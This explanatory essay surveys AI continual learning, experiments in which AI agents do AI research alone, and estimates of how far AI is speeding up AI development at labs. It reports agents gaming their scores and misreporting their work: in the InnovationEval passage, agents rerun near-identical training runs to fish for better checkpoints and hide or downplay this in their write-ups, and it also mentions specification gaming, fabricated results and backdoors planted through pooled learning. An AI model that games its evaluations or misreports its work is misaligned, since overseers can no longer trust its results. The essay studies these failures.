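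Keeping everything in the context would avoid bad summaries, but it takes a lot of memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel calculates the amount for Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Each token in its context takes 320 kilobytes. Someone who reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day gets through nearly 4 million in six months of working days. Keeping those in the context would take about 1.25 terabytes, roughly nine times as much as the model's weights. In training, the weights stored only 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less than a token takes in the context.

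Newer designs compress the context, and Patel doesn't think memory is the fundamental obstacle. His deeper objection is that a person's learning is a kind of compression, which discards most of the detail and leaves better intuitions. The limited *Continual-ARC* results fit this view, since only changes to the weights clearly helped with new rules. Defenders of notes can reply that periodic retraining would do the compressing if it happened often enough.

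### A researcher who forgets every evening

People often compare today's models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes this comparison, as does *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026), which uses the example of the hero of *Memento*, who relies on tattoos and Polaroids in place of new memories. The comparison can be extended to a hypothetical AI researcher, a brilliant one who knew her field thoroughly on 1 January but every evening forgets everything that has happened since. She keeps perfect notes, and each morning she reads them as fast as a language model would.

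She can easily do work that fits into a day, such as coding a well-specified experiment, finding a bug, checking a proof or reproducing someone else's result. She can also manage training runs that last for weeks, since they run without her and she can check the log to see what she was testing. She can contribute to a long project too if somebody divides it into day-long tasks. *AI 2027* describes an early model, Agent-1, that works like this, and likens it to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

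Decisions that depend on old details are harder. Say that on 3 March she tries a larger step size, sees the training go wrong in an odd way and changes it back. Her notes record the change, but they describe the oddity only if she guessed at the time that it would matter in June. "Perfect notes" could mean a complete record or a short one with exactly what she will need. The complete record eventually gets too long even for her to read, and she could write the short one only if she knew in advance what she would need.

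Experienced researchers also have hunches, and can sense from a graph of errors that a run will fail before they can say why. The forgetful researcher's hunches stay as they were on 1 January. Notes can make up for some of this. If she writes down a prediction before every experiment and the result afterwards, she might find after 500 predictions that her ideas about data succeed twice as often as her ideas about network design. That finding is short enough to write down and would improve her choices, but she wouldn't learn from it to see anything new in the graph.

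She would struggle most if the field changed. If her colleagues replaced the transformer in April, she would be a beginner every morning from then on, which corresponds to the paradigm tax. Retraining is like an operation that turns her notes into memories. If she has one every three months and the field changes little in that time, she stays nearly up to date. But if research goes ten times faster, three months contain two and a half years of change at the old pace, and she needs the operation about every nine days to keep up as well as before.

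So she could do most of a research engineer's job and a fair part of a research scientist's, which counts against the view that human-level continual learning has to come first. Faridi (2026) reports, in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, that Kavukcuoglu already credits RSI with a significant part of the lab's recent gains. But the models at such companies work alongside people who remember last month's experiments, so their contribution doesn't show how well they would do alone. The April problem also suggests that once automated researchers started changing their own methods, they would need a quick way to get the new methods into the weights.

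### Why learning on the job may not bring good judgement

Even if continual learning proved necessary, it might not be sufficient. Agent-2 in *AI 2027* learns every day and is nearly as good as the best people at designing and running experiments, but its sense of which experiments are worth running only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at its company. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence, but this combination is realistic.

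One reason is that research choices give slow and noisy feedback. A scientist who makes one big bet every three months sees 40 outcomes in ten years, and luck plays a part in each. A system that needs thousands of examples to learn anything would get little from such a record, even if it retained everything it learned. It would also have to recognise success, and Greenblatt thinks current models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably when they are also trying to score well. A continual learner with this weakness could learn the wrong lessons and retain them.

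Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast adds a condition he calls grindability. Besides having a result that a program can check, a task must allow many copies of an AI to attempt it from the same starting point. Thousands of agents can each try to add a missing feature to an identical copy of some software, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that all tried the same checkout. Patel thinks this helps explain why AI has been slower to master ordinary computer use than programming.

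Small AI experiments are grindable, since a company can train the same small model a thousand times with one change each time. But the company has only one chance to choose what to try in its largest training run, and it can't go back. Experience would therefore probably improve a system's judgement about small experiments well before its judgement about large ones. Hassabis described another gap at the World Economic Forum, saying that coming up with the right question or hypothesis is much harder than solving a problem already posed.

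### Many copies that pool what they learn

Continual learning could also make AI much more capable without any automated research. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines copies of one model doing different jobs throughout the economy and combining what they learn, so one AI in effect learns every job. He thinks such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly with no further progress in algorithms. Patel credits the researcher Beren Millidge with a possible mechanism, in which agents do their jobs and send what they learn to a central "hive mind" model that trains on it in batches. New copies of that model would then start with the experience of all the agents.

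The speed comes from the number of copies. If 10,000 copies each work for a month, the central model has more than 800 years of experience to learn from. A person has to talk to a colleague to learn from their experience, and gets only what the colleague can put into words. In this scenario, AI systems would improve even if premise 2 were false and people still did all the AI research.

Returns would probably diminish, though. Patel says the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might encounter nothing new. He suspects a power law. If the error rate fell with the tenth root of the number of copies, for example, halving it would take a thousand times as many copies. A reader argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI research has a much longer tail of unusual situations than consulting, so even the billionth copy would still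 see something important.

Copies that learn separately end up with different weights, and adding up their changes may not preserve what each copy learned. In the earlier two-weight model, the output is ax + by, and both weights can start at 0. One copy learns that the input (1, 0) should give 2, which moves a to 2. Another learns that (1, 1) should give 6, which moves both weights to 3. Adding the changes gives a = 5 and b = 3, so the merged model outputs 5 and 8, which are both wrong. Averaging the changes gives outputs of 2.5 and 4, which are also wrong. Training on both examples together would find weights that fit both, a = 2 and b = 4, but the central model would then need the data from both jobs.

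**Privacy.** That data often belongs to someone else. Forethought notes that companies selling AI to businesses now win customers by promising never to train on their data, since a firm's private knowledge may be its main advantage over competitors. An AI company could offer to buy the knowledge, perhaps with its own shares. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel expects AI companies to subsidise customers who share their sessions and perhaps withhold the best models from those who refuse. Pooling also creates a security problem, because a user could plant a backdoor (a hidden harmful behaviour) in the model everyone else will use. Patel has no answer for how to prevent this.

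**Learning from little data.** The pooled learning that companies have deployed so far is much narrower than Patel's vision. The model behind Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from over 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which edits people accept. In June 2026 Patel knew of no deployed model that learned different things for different users, because one user's sessions don't provide enough data to train on.

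A firm could avoid most of these problems by paying for a private copy that learns only from its own staff. This is expensive for small customers, because chips run efficiently only when many requests use the same weights at once. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run efficiently, and that a private copy serving one person might be a hundred times less efficient. A large company could generate enough requests, but what its copy learned would stay inside the company instead of being pooled with what other copies learned.

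## How much AI research AI can do alone

Premise 2 requires AI systems, with or without continual learning, to do every part of AI research at least as well as people and at no greater cost. In 2026, several groups had AI agents work alone on research problems for days. The agents did excellent work on some problems and poor work on others, and researchers disagree about why.

### The tasks and the levels of automation

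A research project consists of roughly six tasks: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a model forgets less if its training mixes in old text. She decides to train four small models with different amounts of old text, and picks tests of old and new abilities. She writes the code, then runs it, restarting it when a chip fails. The model trained with the most old text forgets least but also learns least, and she has to work out whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. Then she tries a bigger model, changes the mixture or gives up.

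The research group Epoch AI has a much finer breakdown, modelled on O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks they involve. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each by how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for instance by looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
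| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The ratings are subjective, and they measure how independently AI works rather than how well. A system that writes a whole research paper without help is autonomous even if the paper is bad, so a 5 for every task would not be enough to establish premise 2.

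Researchers have long expected engineering to be automated first. Those who spoke to Owen for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Toner and colleagues arrange the work as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs.

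### Why automating 95% differs from automating everything

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If AI does a share p of the work k times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

If AI can do 95% of the research (p = 0.95) 100 times as fast (k = 100), research overall goes about 17 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster raises the overall speedup, S, only to 19.6. S can never exceed 20, because the remaining 5% takes as long as before. If AI can do all of the research (p = 1), S equals k, so making the AI ten times faster makes research ten times faster, provided nothing else holds it up.

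This is why the last few per cent matter so much to the feedback loop. A speed-up of nearly 20 times would still be enormous, but with 95% of the research automated, further improvements to the AI soon stop making the research faster, and that limit disappears only at 100%.

In the formula, p is a share of working time, so automating 95% of the tasks on a list could give a much lower p if the remaining tasks take the longest. The share can also fall later if progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, which Toner and colleagues describe as an "expanding pie". It could also rise without any new AI ability, since some human tasks may become unnecessary. For example, Epoch AI suggests that memos may not be needed because AI systems might have other ways of communicating with each other.

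### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's own test of more advanced research, InnovationEval, asks an agent to invent a technique for post-training, the later stages of a model's training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to come up with ideas, code them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their best method with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

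On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing baseline. But the method made training much slower, and Sol had inflated the result. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for both. The method also seems to have come from earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best result. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the true mean by chance, so a useless method can look like a discovery. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. If a person has to check every result, an automated researcher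 saves much less time than it seems to.

Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper during training, so the task no longer tested whether they could invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so the task was hard even for models that probably knew the idea.

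SDPO is a single method, though, and published methods are the successes among many attempts, most of which go unreported. A typical human researcher with the same chips might not have found anything as good either. The test shows that these agents could not reliably produce a publishable advance on demand, but it doesn't show how they compare with an average employee of an AI company.

### Answering somebody else's unpublished question

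Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. A paper can also read well while describing experiments that never happened. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of tasks.

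In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. Researchers who had written those papers graded the results as conference submissions. One question was about the personas language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble those it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for chips.

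The agents did all the engineering except for one software bug that people had to fix. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but that the agents had tested them badly and abandoned them too soon. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer rejected every draft and pointed out many of the faults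 that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

The agents at least did not fish for good scores this time. They started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

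The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the core team includes well-known sceptics about runaway self-improvement. The test required a paper at the end, which may have pushed the agents towards writing up negative results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software led to most of the same failures, but Sol overspent instead of underspending and used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

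These models are no longer the newest. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard expected of an employee. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, five models also fell short of the target that month on FrontierML, 25 machine-learning challenges in which agents devise their own experiments and measures of success.

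### Problems with a score to beat

Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt. *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by Anthropic's Jack Clark, collects results of this kind and argues that fully automated AI research is more likely than not by the end of 2028. The table shows some of the trends the essay relies on.

| Task | Earlier best result | Later best result |
|---|---|---|
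| Reproduce a published study from its code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Compete in 75 machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speed up the training code of a small language model | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

A person would need four to eight hours to make the training code in the last row four times faster. On PostTrainBench, where agents post-train small models to do better on standard tests, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April, while versions of the models made by AI companies' own staff scored 51%.

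*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from the company Prime Intellect, reports the largest public experiment with training code, covering 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The task came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which people train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the best human recipe took 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closes 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. None of them found a fundamentally new method, and the successful recipes combined ingredients much like those already in the literature.

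AI agents have also done well at research on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its developers intend. Clark describes an experiment at Anthropic on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people find hard to check. A researcher gave a team of agents a research direction, and the agents worked on their own and found techniques that beat a baseline designed at Anthropic. The experiment was fairly small, and the techniques didn't carry over to a production model. People also supplied the direction and the score to beat, so the agents didn't have to choose a question or decide what would count as an answer.

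A case from OpenAI is harder to classify. GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a prompt that The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes as fairly underspecified. This was development work on a real product, and OpenAI says it saved its researchers several weeks. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company's 81-page technical document on the models doesn't mention this work.

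### Agents that rewrite themselves

In the experiments so far, one AI improves another. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting agent that Sakana AI lists among its results, improves itself, so it is a small working model of the feedback loop. It consists of a language model, whose weights stay fixed, and the program that tells the model how to read files, make edits and check its work. One round goes like this:

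1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. That agent edits its own program.
3. The new version attempts a set of coding problems.
4. If it works well enough, it joins the archive, where later rounds can build on it.

The archive branches, so a version with a mediocre score can still have good descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving the change is beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine runs tests instead.

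The loop works because editing an agent's program is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at the next edit. But a higher score doesn't prove that the agent got better at editing. Random edits would also raise the best score over time if the system kept the good ones, just as the best of ten identical runs beats the average. A direct test would be to give the first and last versions of the agent the same program to improve, with the same budget, and compare how much each improves it.

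Wu, Wen and colleagues make a similar distinction in their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They count repeated optimisation as recursive improvement only if the system also becomes better at producing updates, and they say a convincing study needs independent tests, controls on resources, and several rounds. They found such improvement only in limited settings, and they identify the quality of feedback, independent checking and interactions between updates as the main constraints. One such interaction occurred in the speedrun, where a newer change made two older ones useless and the model Kimi K3 removed them, although they had earned it an earlier record.

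People also still control much of the loop. Parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search procedure never change, and the agent doesn't choose the problems used to decide which versions to keep. AIDE², a 2026 system, comes closer to improving the process that makes the improvements, since it revises the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter, but it too keeps whatever scores better on benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar without a score that could be computed quickly. They gave Fable 5 the logs of their failed trial runs and asked it to improve the agent software. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems.

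### Whether cheap checking explains the pattern

Many researchers think AI automates tasks whose results are easy to check. One reason is that reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of a huge number of attempts, and a program can supply those rewards only if success is easy to recognise. Easy checking also lets an agent try a hundred changes and keep the best one, so it can make progress even when most of its guesses are poor. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect rapid progress on such tasks, especially on making existing systems faster, but don't expect it to produce broad recursive self-improvement.

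The explanation fits most of the results, but not Epoch AI's. Fable 5 did very badly on InnovationEval after doing very well in the speedrun, even though InnovationEval had numerical scores. A shortage of computing power can't be the reason, because Fable 5's best speedrun used at most about 1,700 GPU-hours (8.7 days on eight chips), and it had 3,000 for InnovationEval.

One difference is that the speedrun's score was harder to cheat. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average error was low enough across eight runs, with random settings the agent couldn't change. It added such rules because agents in earlier experiments had exploited the statistics. Even when a score is easy to compute, checking whether a method works can take more work, and agents exploit that difference. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes Fable 5 setting a record for training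 a small image classifier and also gaming the task.

The two tests also differ in how much novelty they require. Known techniques were enough to do well in the speedrun, and because its records are public, Fable 5 may have seen some of them in training. In InnovationEval, agents had to improve on a strong baseline. The tests measure different things and their scores aren't directly comparable, but together the results suggest that having a good metric to optimize helps agents much more when the solution combines things they already know.

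### Whether AI can learn research judgement

The rival view is that judgement is a skill like any other and AI will learn it with enough practice. A company could train a model on past experiments by hiding the outcomes of thousands of them, asking the model which ones succeeded, and rewarding correct answers. This would make judgement easy to check, at least for experiments small enough to run in large numbers.

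There are signs that AI can judge which research is worth doing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite cases in which AI predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed or which next steps were worth taking. They also say that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve, so AI can't yet do even the engineering entirely alone.

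The speedrun is evidence for this view too. Almost all the models found the same promising ideas, but some tested them better than others. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or blamed it for a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas when the recipe changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. In 42 runs, agents discovered without being told that the chips introduce small random differences, and some redesigned their experiments accordingly. Opus 4.8 lacked these habits in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, but they vary so much between models that their absence doesn't look like a fixed limit of the technology.

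But recognising a good idea among several is easier than coming up with one, and agents don't always act on good criticism. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could provide the reward for training better researchers, since their reviewers correctly rejected both papers. They add that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, because both papers were bad. Their main AI reviewer was also too lenient, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts thought hopeless. A model trained on such reviews might learn to write papers that look better without being better.

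If most progress is incremental, as Favaro and Clark argue, great judgement may not be necessary. Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he thinks relatively uncreative systems could still improve themselves, only more slowly. The history of the speedrun suggests how much more slowly. Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's weights that came from original human research, cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, as *An apple picking model for AI R&D* recounts. The recipe that Prime Intellect gave its agents already included Muon, so their success at improving the recipe doesn't show that they could have invented Muon.

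## Whether AI is already speeding up AI development

The agents in those experiments worked alone, but staff at AI companies work with the same models. A model that can't run a research project may still help the people running one work much faster. Such a speed-up would mean that the feedback loop had started, though premise 3 also requires the speed-up to sustain itself.

People who report such a speed-up often mix up four quantities:

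- the share of a company's code that AI writes
- the speed-up of one engineer or researcher, meaning how much more useful work a person does in a day than without AI
- the speed-up of a whole research programme, meaning how much faster the company finds better methods
- the speed-up of capability growth, meaning how much faster its models improve

The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative, because it doesn't show whether total output has grown. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into production. By September the figure was over 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 10 while an AI writes 90, the AI's share is 90% and the total hasn't changed.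 If she still writes 100 lines and the AI adds 900, the share is again 90%, but there is ten times as much code.

### How eight times the code can mean 40% faster progress

Anthropic also said in June that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, of the AI testing nonprofit METR, used this number to estimate first how much AI speeds up a researcher, and then how much it speeds up the research programme.

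Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as reading, thinking and planning experiments. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard one in economics, research output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. If the code grows eightfold and the other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

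A research programme also needs chips for experiments. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the programme's speed depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With no extra chips, researchers who get 2.83 times as much done make the programme 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast.

Models improve through both better methods and larger training runs, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If each used to account for half of the growth in capabilities, and only methods now improve faster, at 1.77 times their earlier rate, the overall speed-up is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.77, or about 1.39 times. So eight times as much code could mean that models improve about 40% faster.

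The square root in the first step is an assumption about how well code can stand in for other work. Code might be useless without more of everything else, as a left shoe is without a right one, or it might replace other work as margarine replaces butter. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the calculation above and higher when substitution is easier. If β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, g is how many times more code a person now produces per hour of coding, M is the growth in total code and U is the researcher's speed-up, then

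$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

The first three columns of results below are Kwa's and assume eight times as much code. The last column uses the same equations but assumes 45 times as much, because Anthropic reported in its filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 level.

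| σ | Code per hour of coding | Time spent coding | Researcher speed-up, 8 times the code | Researcher speed-up, 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

When researchers produce eight times as much code, the estimated research speedup hardly depends on σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work, so they must be producing far more code per hour to reach that total. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their day on code, and a smaller gain per hour explains the total. These effects nearly cancel only when the growth in code is close to e², about 7.4 times. At 45 times the code, the estimate ranges from under 4 to over 12 depending on σ, so the volume of code becomes a weaker guide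 to the speed of research as AI writes more of it.

All this assumes that the new code is as good as the old. Kwa gives three reasons it might not be. First, AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers' finished work was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. At Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83, an eightfold increase in code shrinks to a 4.4-fold one. In a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, the researcher's speed-up then falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Second, people ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. Third, some people may be writing more code because it has become fun.

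Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it. It then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the baseline in the next two quarters, though newer models don't seem much wordier. The objection about barely useful code is harder to dismiss now that the figure has gone from 8 to over 45 in a single quarter, since useful work is unlikely to have grown nearly sixfold in three months. But the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, a speed-up of 2.83 would become 3.2. Kwa estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 for the second quarter, and says that others at METR disagree.

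### Timing engineers and asking them

A randomised trial can directly measure how much AI speeds up individual developers. If chance decides which tasks a developer may use AI for, a difference in speed must come from the AI or from luck. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

AI's popularity has made such trials difficult to run. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from it, so leaving them out makes the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but called its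 data very weak evidence of how much more.

In a March 2026 survey at Anthropic, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to explain what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. In that survey, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

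Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce a reported fourfold gain to about 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate, but nobody knows whether people at Anthropic in 2026 overestimate by the same amount. Even an accurate self-report would describe a person's output, not the company's progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on capability growth is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

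Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

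METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval covers statistical noise but not the analyst's choices, such as which models to include. Across reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, it is 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or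 3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for one sudden jump, with the model called Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased internal models make that argument much harder to believe.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If growth is now 1.9 times as fast as before, that share means AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Using the all-developer figure of 1.4 instead gives about 1.3. The uncertainty about the size of the acceleration therefore matters at least as much as the uncertainty about AI's share. METR also thinks that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people,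 though researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs of life" in that area.

The code figures allow a crude check on this. Applying the three steps described earlier to each quarter's code figure, with σ at 1, gives capability growth of 1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.9 times the old rate from the last quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. The average is about 1.4, less than the 1.9 METR measured over the same year. The difference would fit METR's view that something besides AI helped in late 2025. But this is weak support, because each step relies on a debatable assumption and the final quarter's result depends heavily on σ.

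### What outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could say that it had seen this material but not what it showed, so readers can examine the benchmark result themselves but have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

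METR disclosed two other problems. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the gain in research speed from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, with an uncertainty range too wide to distinguish that figure from 2. METR's *Review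 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. She also estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to produce the doubling. Larger training runs account for part of capability growth, so methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI. If experiments need labour and chips equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises the figure to perhaps 10 times because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Each researcher would then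 do ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having nine extra colleagues.

Staff at Anthropic have informally reported gains of about 12 times, and Cotra notes that this closely matches her own result. But her calculation assumes that AI caused most of the doubling, so its result can't be evidence that AI did. The match is evidence only to the extent that the self-reports are accurate.

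### What the companies say about themselves

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is closer to premise 2 than lines of code are. But Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and a share of the work, like a share of the code, doesn't measure speed. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects without the research programme going any faster than it would have under people.

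OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) tracks pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power, so the fall should have slowed.

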